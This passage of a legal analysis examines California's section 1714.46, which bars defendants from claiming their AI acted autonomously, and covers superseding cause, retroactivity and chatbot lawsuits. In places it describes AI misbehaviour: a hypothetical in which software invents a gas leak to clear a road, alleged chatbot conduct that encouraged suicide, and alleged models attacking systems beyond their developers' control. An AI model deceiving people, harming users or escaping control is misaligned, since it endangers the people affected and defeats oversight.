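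The family's better argument is that AB 316 only clarified existing law. In *Western Security Bank v. Superior Court* (1997), the California Supreme Court held that such a statute can govern earlier events, and the committees that handled AB 316 often described it as a clarification. But courts have the final say on what the law used to be, as the Supreme Court emphasized in *McClung v. Employment Development Department* (2004). In that case, the Legislature had declared that an amendment on workplace harassment merely restated existing law. The court had previously interpreted the old statute the opposite way, so it treated the amendment as a change and did not apply it to past conduct.

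The family would be better placed than the plaintiff in *McClung*, because no California court had approved the autonomy defense. But some evidence suggests that AB 316 changed the law rather than clarified it. The Legislature did not declare in the bill that it was restating existing law. The Senate's final floor analysis repeats the fiscal committee's prediction that "the elimination of a defense" could help plaintiffs win, which implies that the bill changed the law. In a later floor analysis, staff noted that no statute explicitly governed AI autonomy as a defense, so there was no earlier provision to clarify.

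The presumption against retroactivity probably prevails, so the company could raise the autonomy defense in a lawsuit over a death in 2025. The defense might not help much, because a judge could still reject it under the ordinary law of causation. No published ruling appears to have settled the retroactivity question by early December 2026.

### Federal courts and defendants outside California

Many AI lawsuits will reach federal courts, which can hear disputes between citizens of different states when more than $75,000 is at stake. Under *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938), a federal court in such a case applies state substantive law and federal procedural rules. A federal judge should apply Section 1714.46 to a California claim because it is substantive: it determines whether certain facts can excuse a defendant. A defendant might argue that "may not assert" is a rule of pleading, but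 the judge could still strike the defense, because federal rules allow a judge to strike a legally insufficient defense and this one would be insufficient under California law.

When California law is unclear, a federal appeals court can ask the California Supreme Court for an answer. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, did this in *Myers* and could also ask whether section 1714.46 applies retroactively. The section does not govern claims under federal law. If a company used AI to fix prices, section 1714.46 would bar the autonomy defense against a claim under California's antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, but not against a claim under the federal Sherman Act.

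A company outside California can dispute the court's power over it, known as personal jurisdiction, and can separately argue that another state's law applies. Section 1714.46 addresses neither objection. The state's employment rules on automated decisions are more explicit about out-of-state businesses. According to Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace*, they apply to employers with five or more employees, wherever the business is located, if at least one of those employees is in California.

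A California court has power over an out-of-state company if the company deliberately did business in the state and the lawsuit arises from or relates to that business. A Texas developer that sells subscriptions to Californians would usually meet this test. A small developer that posts a free model online, without seeking customers in California, has a stronger argument that the court lacks power over it. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the Ninth Circuit applied the test broadly to online business, allowing a Californian to sue a Canadian e-commerce company in California for allegedly taking his data during an online purchase.

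California courts choose between two states' laws by first checking whether the laws differ and whether each state has an interest in applying its own. If so, the court applies the law of the state whose interests would suffer more if its law were not applied. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied this method to a brokerage whose Georgia staff recorded calls with California clients without telling them, which Georgia law allowed but California law prohibited. The court applied California law but did not allow damages for past calls. A Californian injured at home by a Texas company's chatbot would have a good case for applying section 1714.46.

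People injured outside California may find it harder to rely on the section, even against a California company. In *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), the California Supreme Court applied Oklahoma's time limit to a Californian's claim over asbestos exposure in Oklahoma decades earlier. By similar reasoning, if a Florida family sued a California AI developer in California, Florida law could still govern the developer's defenses.

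## What the law bars and what defendants may still argue

Superseding cause is the existing California doctrine closest to the autonomy defense. How much section 1714.46 limits defendants depends mainly on whether they can still use that doctrine to blame an AI system.

### How superseding cause works

Superseding cause becomes an issue only once the evidence supports findings that the defendant was careless and that the accident would not have happened without that carelessness. The defendant then argues that a later event was so far outside the danger the defendant had created that liability would be unfair. In its notes for judges, the Judicial Council of California quotes a 1965 appeal decision, *Ewart v. Southern California Gas Co.*, on this order of analysis.

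Courts take their framework from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of American tort law. Under Section 440, the source of the phrase "a third person or other force", a superseding cause excuses a careless defendant even if the carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm. Section 441 defines the broader category of intervening forces, which actively help produce the harm after the defendant's careless act.

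Most intervening forces do not excuse the defendant. If a builder leaves a trench open and the wind blows a cyclist into it, the wind does not excuse the builder, because a careful builder would have expected it. In *Jackson v. Ryder Truck Rental* (1993), excerpted by Alexi, a California appeal court explained that an intervening force becomes superseding when it is highly unusual or extraordinary and therefore unforeseeable.

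Section 442 lists six considerations for telling the two apart. Three concern the event: whether it caused a different kind of harm than the defendant's carelessness would otherwise have caused, whether it looks extraordinary in hindsight, and whether it operated independently of the situation the defendant had created. The other three concern third parties: whether a third person's act or failure to act caused the event, whether that act was a wrong against the plaintiff, and how blameworthy it was.

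California juries receive a shorter test, CACI No. 432. The defendant must prove all of the following:

1. The third party acted after the defendant did.
2. A reasonable person would consider the third party's conduct a highly unusual or extraordinary response to the situation.
3. The defendant did not know, and had no reason to expect, that the third party would act carelessly or wrongfully.
4. The third party's conduct led to a different kind of harm from the kind that someone could reasonably have expected from the defendant's conduct.

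The fourth requirement is often the hardest to meet. In *Akins v. County of Sonoma* (1967), the California Supreme Court held that an unforeseeable event does not excuse a defendant if it led to a foreseeable type of injury. A later appellate decision, *Chanda v. Federal Home Loans Corp.* (2013), added that only the "general character" of the event or harm has to be foreseeable, not the precise way it came about.

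### How an AI's act might have qualified

Before 2026, a company could have argued that its AI system's unexpected act was an "other force" under section 440. The act would have met the timing requirement because it came after the company had built and released the system. The company could have called the act extraordinary because its engineers had never seen the system do such a thing and had written no rule requiring it. A machine cannot commit a legal wrong, but that would not have mattered, because in *Ash v. North American Title Co.* (2014) an appeal court accepted that an unforeseeable bankruptcy could be a superseding cause.

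CACI No. 432 assumes a named third party who misbehaved, so the company would have had to ask the judge to rewrite it. That request had some basis. A party is entitled to a correct instruction on any theory that substantial evidence supports, according to *Slothower v. Inalliance* (2014), a decision excerpted in Alexi's *What is the test for a superseding cause?*

The company would have had more trouble showing independence. *Akins* describes a superseding cause as having an "independent origin", and an AI system's behavior originates in the training, instructions and permissions that people gave it. A vandal who tampers with a robot, by contrast, acts for his own reasons. A deployer might have done a little better with this argument than a developer. For example, a hospital that bought a sealed diagnostic system, and whose only mistake was training its nurses badly, could more plausibly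 have argued that an odd diagnosis was unrelated to that mistake.

The word "extraordinary" would also have caused trouble because jurors could take it to mean either unpredictable or unlike anything an ordinary person would do, as an appeal court noted in *Campodonico v. State Auto Parks* (1970). Only the first meaning is correct. AI systems regularly make mistakes that no person would make, such as inventing a court case or reading a shadow as a wall. Engineers may know that such mistakes happen, so an error can be foreseeable even when it is bizarre by human standards.

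### Three readings of the ban

Subdivision (b) bans the autonomy defense, while subdivision (c) preserves "any other affirmative defense" and evidence on causation and foreseeability. Superseding cause is an affirmative defense that concerns causation and foreseeability. A company that calls its AI's act a superseding cause therefore seems to raise a defense that subdivision (b) bans and subdivision (c) preserves. Courts could resolve this conflict in three ways.

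Under a narrow reading, section 1714.46 bars a company only from arguing that it is not liable simply because the AI caused the harm. The company could still plead the AI's act as a superseding cause and try to prove each requirement of that defense.

Under a middle reading, the company also cannot present the AI's act as a superseding cause. It may still use evidence about the AI's behavior for any other purpose, such as showing that the company was careful or that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

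Under a broad reading of AB 316, the company cannot present evidence that the AI was unpredictable, because jurors might then blame the AI.

**The narrow reading** has some support in the Legislature's records. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in June 2025 that the bill "simply prevents defendants from asserting that AI caused the harm on its own". In *Acting with AI*, a paper on liability for AI agents, Yao (2026) similarly writes that the law bars autonomy as a "standalone defense".

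But no such standalone defense existed. A lawyer who wanted to blame an AI system had to deny causation or plead superseding cause. If a defendant could escape subdivision (b) by relabeling the argument, the subdivision would do almost nothing, and courts avoid interpretations that leave a statute without effect. The wording of subdivision (c) also suggests that relabeling is not enough, because it preserves any *other* affirmative defense, which most naturally means any except the one that subdivision (b) abolishes.

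The best evidence against the narrow reading is in the California Assembly's analysis for its final vote. The staff explained superseding cause, citing section 441 of the Restatement, and then wrote that the bill would stop developers and users from pointing to an AI's supposedly autonomous conduct as an "independent cause". Yao's paper also fits the middle reading in one respect, because it describes the law as a move away from the idea that an AI's action breaks the chain of human accountability.

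**The broad reading** rests mainly on one sentence in the same Assembly analysis. The staff predicted defendants would argue that an AI "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". The Assembly's privacy committee quoted the sentence in May. Taken literally, it means the bill would bar a company from telling the jury that nobody could have predicted what its system did.

That sentence no longer holds after the September amendment. The staff wrote it in March, when the bill had no subdivision (c), and reprinted it unchanged in September. By then the Senate had added subdivision (c), which expressly protects evidence relevant to foreseeability. Whether anyone could have predicted the system's behavior is highly relevant to foreseeability.

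The passage about an "independent cause" probably also dates from March, so it is imperfect evidence for the middle reading. But subdivision (c) contradicts the sentence about foreseeability, not this passage. A court should adopt the middle reading because it gives effect to both subdivisions.

AB 316 also limits defendants less than it first appears to. To prove superseding cause, a company must show that both the AI's act and the kind of harm were unforeseeable. A company that can show this can use the same evidence to deny legal cause. It may even be better off doing so, because the plaintiff has the burden of proving legal cause.

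Under the standard instruction on causation, CACI No. 430, which does not mention foreseeability, jurors decide whether the defendant's carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm. They normally hear about foreseeability as a limit on causation through the instructions on superseding cause. A company that cannot request one of those instructions for its AI's act would need the judge to write a neutral instruction on unforeseeable harm. The judge should agree, since jurors can make little use of evidence on foreseeability without being told how it bears on causation.

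### XYZ Corp. and its untested software

The Assembly's staff illustrated the bill with XYZ Corp., a hypothetical California company that develops navigation software for autonomous vehicles. XYZ markets the software as highly reliable and extensively tested, but to save money it has skipped several recommended safety protocols and has not adequately tested how the software responds to construction zones. When a vehicle using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, the software misinterprets the data and accelerates instead of stopping, and the vehicle severely injures a pedestrian.

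The staff concluded that the pedestrian could win a negligence case. A company that sells navigation software owes a duty of care to the public as well as its customers, and a reasonable company would have tested for ordinary conditions such as road closures. The staff found factual cause because the accident would not have happened without the defective software, and legal cause because navigation software has to handle closures. XYZ could still argue that the vehicle's manufacturer was partly at fault for leaving out a manual override.

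According to the staff, a ruling that the AI's autonomy was an independent cause could have defeated the pedestrian's claim entirely. They wrote that courts were weighing this defense case by case, although their analysis also calls it legally untested. Under AB 316, they wrote, the pedestrian would win by proving flaws in XYZ's design or testing, whatever the AI "decided".

XYZ's superseding cause defense would almost certainly have failed without AB 316. A collision with a pedestrian is the kind of harm to expect from badly tested navigation software, so XYZ could not meet the fourth requirement of CACI No. 432. Section 449 of the Restatement, quoted in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), also weighs against the defense. Under that section, a third person's act does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act is what makes the defendant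 careless. The section is about people, but its logic applies equally to software. Companies test navigation systems at road closures because the systems might misread the closures.

The staff also didn't address whether skipping the tests caused the crash, which would matter at trial. XYZ was careless in skipping tests, so the pedestrian must connect the crash to the missing tests as well as to the defective software. This closure was unmarked. If the recommended protocols covered only construction zones with cones and signs, XYZ could argue that it would have passed every test and released the same software. Subdivision (c) protects this ordinary causation argument.

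### The same crash after thorough testing

Now suppose that XYZ followed every recommended protocol. It tested the software on thousands of marked and unmarked closures and paid outside engineers to look for failures. The vehicle accelerates because low sun on a sheet of wet plastic makes the closed lane look like an open ramp. Nobody in the industry has recorded such an error, and no known test would have revealed it.

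| What XYZ wants to tell the jury | Narrow reading | Middle reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We tested as carefully as any company could" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| "No known test would have revealed this error" | Allowed | Allowed | Probably barred |
| "Nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm" | Allowed | Allowed | Barred if it relies on the AI's unpredictability |
| "The software's act was a superseding cause" | Allowed if evidence supports it | Barred | Barred |
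| "The software acted by itself, so we are not liable" | Barred | Barred | Barred |

Under both the narrow and middle readings, XYZ would probably defeat the negligence claim because it had done what a careful company would do. The pedestrian could not prove breach, so the jury would never reach the question of superseding cause. XYZ's engineers could explain the glare, the plastic sheet and the limits of existing tests. They could also testify that nobody told the software to accelerate, because that is a fact about how the accident happened.

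Under the broad reading, jurors would learn that XYZ had run thousands of tests but not why the tests had missed the problem. Section 1714.46 restricts only defendants, so the pedestrian's expert could still testify that XYZ had put an unpredictable machine on the road, and XYZ could not reply.

Even where the evidence is allowed, a defendant takes a risk by emphasizing that its system was unpredictable, because a careful company might have responded by limiting the system's speed, keeping a person watching it or delaying its release. Yao discusses the related problem of how specifically a court should describe a harm when asking whether it was foreseeable. A developer cannot predict each error, but some scholars argue that errors of this general class are foreseeable. Yao accepts that this argument helps establish a duty of care but thinks it does not settle how to divide fault among several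 parties.

XYZ would argue that nobody could have foreseen that sunlight on wet plastic would make a closed lane look like a ramp. The pedestrian would argue that anyone could foresee a self-driving vehicle misreading a road and hitting someone. She would probably be right, because California's rule in *Chanda* favors the more general description. XYZ's better argument is that it did not breach its duty, because it took every reasonable precaution against a foreseeable danger.

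The narrow and middle readings lead to different trials only when a company was careless, its AI then did something bizarre, and the harm was of an unusual kind. Suppose XYZ skipped the construction-zone tests and its software could also place emergency calls. Stuck at a closure, the software reports a nonexistent gas leak, apparently to get the road cleared, and a resident falls on the stairs during the evacuation. Better testing would have prevented the call, but testing navigation software isn't meant to prevent falls on stairs. XYZ could plead the false report as a superseding cause under the narrow reading, but under the middle reading it would have to argue that its carelessness was not the legal cause of the fall. The evidence would be much the same under either reading, and the verdict might be too.

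Careful testing would not necessarily protect XYZ from a strict product liability claim, and superseding cause would be a poor alternative defense. In *Collins v. Navistar* (2013), someone threw a piece of concrete at a truck, and the plaintiffs blamed the design of its windshield. The trial judge gave the jury a version of CACI No. 433, the instruction on criminal acts as superseding causes. According to the Judicial Council of California's notes, the appeal court held that this was an error because the instruction's demanding foreseeability test made no sense in a design defect case.

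### The objection that the law creates strict liability

TechNet warned about strict liability because it assumed the ban would remove foreseeability, careful design and user error from the case. A plaintiff would then have to show little more than that an AI system was involved in the harm.

The Assembly's privacy committee and the Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the bill left the ordinary rules of liability and proof in place. Law firms that advise companies have since reached the same conclusion. Baker Botts writes that the law does not create strict liability and that companies can still use their testing, safeguards and records to show that they acted appropriately. O'Melveny's summary is less precise, describing defendants as legally responsible for harm caused by their development or use of AI unless another defense relieves them. Read literally, that would presume defendants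 liable unless they established a defense, but in a negligence case the plaintiff must first prove carelessness.

TechNet's objection holds only under the broad reading. Under that reading, a company could not explain why it failed to anticipate an accident, so it would have great difficulty showing that it was careful. Subdivision (c) addresses the objection by letting defendants present evidence about foreseeability. It also lets them present evidence that other people were at fault, which covers user error.

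Defendants can probably still argue that they designed the system carefully, although subdivision (c) does not mention careful design. Subdivision (b) does not prohibit evidence of care, which usually bears on foreseeability, and a company sued for negligence must be able to argue that it was careful. A plaintiff would therefore have a weak argument that the Legislature left out careful design on purpose.

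### Does the law change anything?

Section 1714.46 may well only restate what courts would have decided anyway. Baker Botts calls the autonomy defense "always legally questionable". The XYZ example supports that view, since the company would have lost under decades-old rules. The privacy committee's staff also thought the defense was unlikely to succeed, and added in a footnote that ChatGPT gave the same answer when they asked it on 3 May 2025.

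Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general rules of tort, contract and criminal law already handle new technologies well, and that legislators who rush to write special rules tend to produce brittle ones. Section 1714.46 avoids most of the dangers he describes because it creates no agency, license or new duty, but the loose wording of its third subdivision is a small example of that brittleness.

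The law might matter more in the cases the privacy committee's staff had in mind, where nobody can trace the harm to a human design choice. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that the law has assigned responsibility for AI based on the user's control over the output and the developer's ability to foresee harm, and that agentic systems weaken both at once. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), autonomy obscures both foreseeability and the standard of care, which protects defendants from claims based on fault.

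If these papers are right, section 1714.46 will often do little to help people injured in such cases. A plaintiff must identify a careless decision to have a negligence case, and removing a defense does not change that. XYZ, for example, loses the autonomy defense but still wins because it tested carefully.

The ban is more useful when the AI's act cannot be traced to a design choice but somebody was careless in another way, such as letting the system run unsupervised. A company in that position would be most tempted to blame the AI. Before 2026, it would have had some chance of success, because superseding cause is generally a question for the jury. A judge could reject the defense as a matter of law only if the facts allowed one reasonable conclusion. Even a weak defense helps a defendant if a jury might accept it, because the plaintiff has to consider that risk when deciding whether to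 settle.

Section 1714.46 therefore probably changes few rules about who should win. Its main practical effect is to let judges reject the autonomy defense before trial, whereas some juries might previously have heard it.

### Enforcing the ban in court

The statute does not specify how a plaintiff should enforce it, so she must rely on ordinary procedure. Her first opportunity comes when the company files its answer. If the answer pleads that the company's AI autonomously caused the harm, she can file a demurrer, which asks the judge to rule the defense legally insufficient even if the alleged facts are true. She normally has ten days after receiving the answer to file it. She can also move to strike the defense as improper.

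Few defendants will plead outright that the AI acted on its own. A company is more likely to blame "independent or intervening causes", a phrase that could cover a vandal, a storm or the company's own software. A judge would probably let that defense stand at the pleading stage. The plaintiff can then send written questions that require the company to state the facts behind it. If the answers show that the supposed independent cause is the AI system, she can ask for summary adjudication, a ruling before trial that the defense has no merit.

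Shortly before trial, she can file a motion in limine, a request that the judge keep certain arguments or evidence from the jury. She could ask the judge to bar lawyers and witnesses from suggesting that the company is not liable because the AI acted alone. That would be better than asking to exclude all evidence that the AI was unpredictable, which would conflict with subdivision (c) and, if granted, might give the company grounds for appeal.

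Some testimony will support both a permitted argument and the forbidden one. An engineer's statement that "the system chose this route without any instruction from us" is relevant to foreseeability, but jurors may also hear it as an excuse. Under section 355 of California's Evidence Code, when evidence is admissible for one purpose but not another, the judge must, if a party asks, restrict it to its proper purpose and instruct the jury accordingly.

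The plaintiff should ask for such an instruction even if no lawyer breaks the rule, because jurors may blame the AI on their own. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. Each participant read two of four short scenarios, which included a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and a harmful weight-loss plan, and divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. About 36% assigned some of it to the AI.

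The researchers then told the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user rather than to the company that had deployed the AI.

Unlike jurors in a real trial, participants read short descriptions alone, heard no lawyers and did not deliberate. All of them received the message about legal personhood, so some may have changed their answers simply because they were asked twice. Still, the results suggest that an instruction that only rules out blaming the AI could leave an injured person worse off. The judge should also remind jurors that they may assign fault to the plaintiff only for her own carelessness.

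The plaintiff may have to draft this instruction herself. The Advisory Committee on Civil Jury Instructions (2026), which proposes changes to California's standard instructions, circulated a set of revisions for comment until 11 March. They covered subjects from police use of deadly force to elder abuse, but included nothing on section 1714.46 and no change to CACI No. 432. *Cal. R. 2.1050*, the rule of court on jury instructions, strongly encourages judges to use the standard ones, so a judge may be cautious about a new text. A short and neutral version would have the best chance:

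An AI system cannot be legally responsible for harm, and jurors may not excuse a defendant because the system acted on its own. They may consider how the system behaved when deciding whether the defendant used reasonable care and whether this kind of harm was foreseeable.

The company may respond by requesting a version of CACI No. 432 that names its AI system as the third party. Under the middle reading, the judge should refuse, because a court does not have to give an instruction that misstates the law. If the judge gives it anyway and the company wins, the plaintiff can appeal, but she may not get a new trial. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), the California Supreme Court held that a mistaken jury instruction in a civil case never leads to automatic reversal. She would have to show that the jury would probably have reached a better result for her without the mistaken instruction.

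## How the rule works in the main kinds of AI lawsuit

AI companies have so far defended themselves in lawsuits mostly with arguments that section 1714.46 does not affect. They deny that their software is a product, blame the person who used it, or invoke federal law. The section's effect depends on the kind of claim, and is smallest where the plaintiff must prove what somebody at the company knew or intended.

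### Design defects in chatbots

The best-known recent suits concern chatbots and usually include strict product liability claims. To decide whether a design is defective, California courts use the consumer expectations test and the risk-benefit test, the second of which the California Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff need only show that the design was a substantial factor in the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Jurors weigh how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what its cost and drawbacks would have been.

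In *Soule*, the 1994 case on mistaken jury instructions, the court also limited the consumer expectations test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. It is unclear whether a chatbot qualifies, because any juror can have a view on whether a chatbot should encourage a suicide, but few could say how a company should train a model never to do so.

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, relies on both tests in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco. He alleges that GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, confirmed his belief that he was Jesus Christ and encouraged him to attempt suicide in the spring of 2025. He argues that ordinary consumers do not expect a chatbot to reinforce delusions during a mental health crisis. On the risks and benefits of the design, he alleges that OpenAI could already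 end conversations automatically and did so when users asked for copyrighted material.

If Lines can prove that, OpenAI will struggle to show that a safer design was infeasible. It could still argue that ending every conversation about suicide would hurt the people those conversations help. Robin Feldman, a law professor interviewed for the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, expects courts to weigh an alleged defect against how fixing it would affect the product.

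The autonomy defense would be nearly useless to OpenAI under either test, because a manufacturer that tells jurors its chatbot encouraged a suicide without any human instruction is more or less describing a defect in its product.

Even under strict liability, a manufacturer must warn only of dangers that were known or knowable when it distributed the product. A company sued for failure to warn can argue that the danger was neither known nor knowable at that time without claiming that its model acted on its own.

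Lines's evidence of what OpenAI knew is uneven. He cites figures the company published in October 2025, which show that about 0.07% of weekly users had possible signs of psychosis or mania. His lawyers convert this into 800,000 people out of 800 million, but the correct number is 560,000. A bigger problem is that OpenAI published the figures months after the suicide attempt, so they prove little about what it knew in early 2025 unless it had similar data by then. His allegation that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024 does concern the relevant period.

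### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability applies only if the chatbot is a product. The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida suit against Character.AI that California's legislative staff had examined. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of the company's characters.

Character Technologies asked a federal court to dismiss the case in January 2025. It argued that it provided a service and, according to George Mason University's teaching slides *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), that the First Amendment prohibits tort liability for allegedly harmful speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose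 from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

Conway's ruling was one trial judge's decision, under Florida law, on whether a complaint could go forward. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, overstated its significance by welcoming it as "a tidal shift". The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

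Earlier decisions under California law support both sides. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply strict liability to the ideas in a book, but suggested in passing that software might be a product if it failed to do what it was designed to do. In 2023, a Los Angeles judge overseeing coordinated suits against social media companies rejected the product liability claims but let a negligence claim continue. Feldman asks whether AI models are more like "libraries with information" or "active advisors or participants".

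Section 1714.46 will matter more if California judges decide that a chatbot is not a product, because plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence. Foreseeability is more important in negligence cases, so a company has more reason to argue that its model was unpredictable.

### OpenAI's defenses in *Raine*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint* pleads strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, and a claim under California's unfair competition law. They alleged that ChatGPT had taken on "the role of confidant and therapist", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, and that OpenAI never stopped the conversations although it had the means to.

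OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It pleaded misuse, breach of its terms of use, lack of causation and immunity under Section 230.

In its misuse defense, OpenAI blames Adam. Under California law, misuse excuses a manufacturer only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI may find this hard to prove, since it is not extraordinary for a troubled teenager to confide in a chatbot. But even if the defense succeeded, it would be because of what a person did with ChatGPT.

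The terms of use required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI's argument here relies on its contract with the user, and may be weak because California generally lets minors cancel their contracts. But the company can also use the same facts as evidence of misuse.

OpenAI denied causation, saying that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Because this is a denial, the Raines must prove causation. The denial also relies on a claim that ChatGPT often did what its makers wanted, which is hard to reconcile with an argument that it acted independently of them.

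A California appeal court also set a rule on suicide in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A careless defendant can be liable if the carelessness caused a mental illness that led to an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. If the person understood the act and could have resisted the impulse, the suicide is an independent intervening force and the defendant is not liable. Jurors applying this rule would consider Adam's state of mind and could find for OpenAI without deciding whether the chatbot acted on its own.

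A Section 230 defense comes closest to the autonomy defense. Section 230 protects an online service from being treated as the publisher of information from "another information content provider", so a company that invokes it must attribute the harmful text to someone else. OpenAI would be making an ordinary Section 230 argument if it attributed the text to the user. Attributing it to the model would be the autonomy defense under federal law, and should fail because the statute defines a content provider as a "person or entity" and an AI system is not a legal person.

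Courts have been narrowing the immunity. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, courts distinguish claims about other people's content from claims about a platform's own design or its failure to warn. Defendants who lose on immunity can still contest duty, injury and causation. In December 2025, for example, a federal judge in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because New York product liability law requires a physical injury.

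None of OpenAI's four defenses depends on ChatGPT having acted on its own, so section 1714.46 does not bar any of them. Baker Botts writes that some AI developers "have attempted to assert" the autonomy defense, but neither *Raine* nor *Garcia* is an example. No verdict in *Raine* had been reported by early December 2026.

### The complaints that cite section 1714.46

At least two complaints against OpenAI cite the section, both filed in San Francisco in mid-2026. One is Lines's, and the other is Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), dated 11 June. In the Carrier complaint, a Canadian mother sues over the suicide of her daughter, Alice. She alleges that Alice expressed suicidal thoughts to GPT-4o about 41 times between January 2024 and July 2025, and that OpenAI's systems never blocked or ended a conversation. She concedes that some replies were appropriate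 on the surface.

The two complaints share lawyers and contain almost the same three paragraphs on section 1714.46. The lawyers quote subdivision (b) in full, assert that it applies, and conclude that OpenAI may not argue that GPT-4o "autonomously caused" the harm. They do not mention subdivision (c) in these paragraphs. They paraphrase the statute as covering anyone who "developed, modified, or operated" the AI, but the statutory word is "used", not "operated". The difference should not matter here because OpenAI developed GPT-4o.

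Timing could be a more serious obstacle. Lines attempted suicide in the spring of 2025 and Alice died that summer, months before the section took effect. The lawyers do not explain in these paragraphs why the section should apply to earlier events, and the presumption against retroactivity probably favors OpenAI. In Carrier's case, OpenAI could also argue that Canadian law governs an injury to someone living in Canada.

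Neither plaintiff needs the section in order to state a claim, because both blame OpenAI's design choices, including features meant to create emotional dependency, and a plaintiff does not have to anticipate a defense in the complaint. The paragraphs serve mainly as a warning. A judge would have to rule on them only if OpenAI pleaded the autonomy defense or offered evidence that seemed to depend on it.

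That may be why web and news searches on 6 December 2026 found no court decision that cites section 1714.46. The searches did not cover court dockets, so an unreported order from a trial judge could exist.

Judges in the ChatGPT cases have mostly dealt with procedure and urgent requests. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI, so that one judge would handle them together. He stayed the cases until a trial judge could take over, as reported in MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Despite the title, some of the plaintiffs are suing over their own injuries. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) more accurately describes the claims as psychological harm to the plaintiffs or their relatives.

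In April 2026 Judge Harold Kahn of the same court ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May. The man's former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fueled his delusions about her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order did not decide who was liable.

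On the same day, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss a suit against OpenAI on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI had objected to a parallel lawsuit in state court. This ruling was also about which case could proceed.

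More suits are headed to the coordinated proceeding. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that his father lives in Lebanon, so this case may raise the same question as Carrier's about which country's law applies.

Defendants are likely to make other arguments instead, as OpenAI did in a case outside California. A woman sued the company over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Section 1714.46 would allow both arguments in California, since they concern foreseeability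 and duty.

In one recent case, the plaintiffs rather than the defendants emphasize autonomy. In November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked the San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the state's unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies' models carried out cyberattacks "without human intervention" and that the companies cannot reliably control the models.

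Section 1714.46 does not stop plaintiffs from arguing this. The groups also quote years of warnings by AI executives, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". A company whose leaders have publicly given such warnings will find it hard to argue in court that loss of control was unforeseeable.

But the groups may have trouble invoking the section themselves. It applies when AI has allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the incidents they describe include intrusions into other organizations' systems. The groups would have to show that the AI harmed them too.

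### Claims that require intent or knowledge

Section 1714.46 is about what caused the harm. Fraud, some defamation claims and some discrimination claims also require a particular state of mind, and a company can deny that it had that state of mind without blaming its AI.

Suppose a car dealer's chatbot tells a customer that a used van has never been in a crash. The van has been in two, both listed in records available to the chatbot. To prove fraud, the customer must show that the dealer knew the statement was false and intended her to rely on it. The dealer replies that nobody on the staff knew what the chatbot had told her. This denial of knowledge defeats the fraud claim if the jury believes it.

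Subdivision (c) does not mention intent, but that should not hurt the dealer, because the customer still has to prove every element of fraud.

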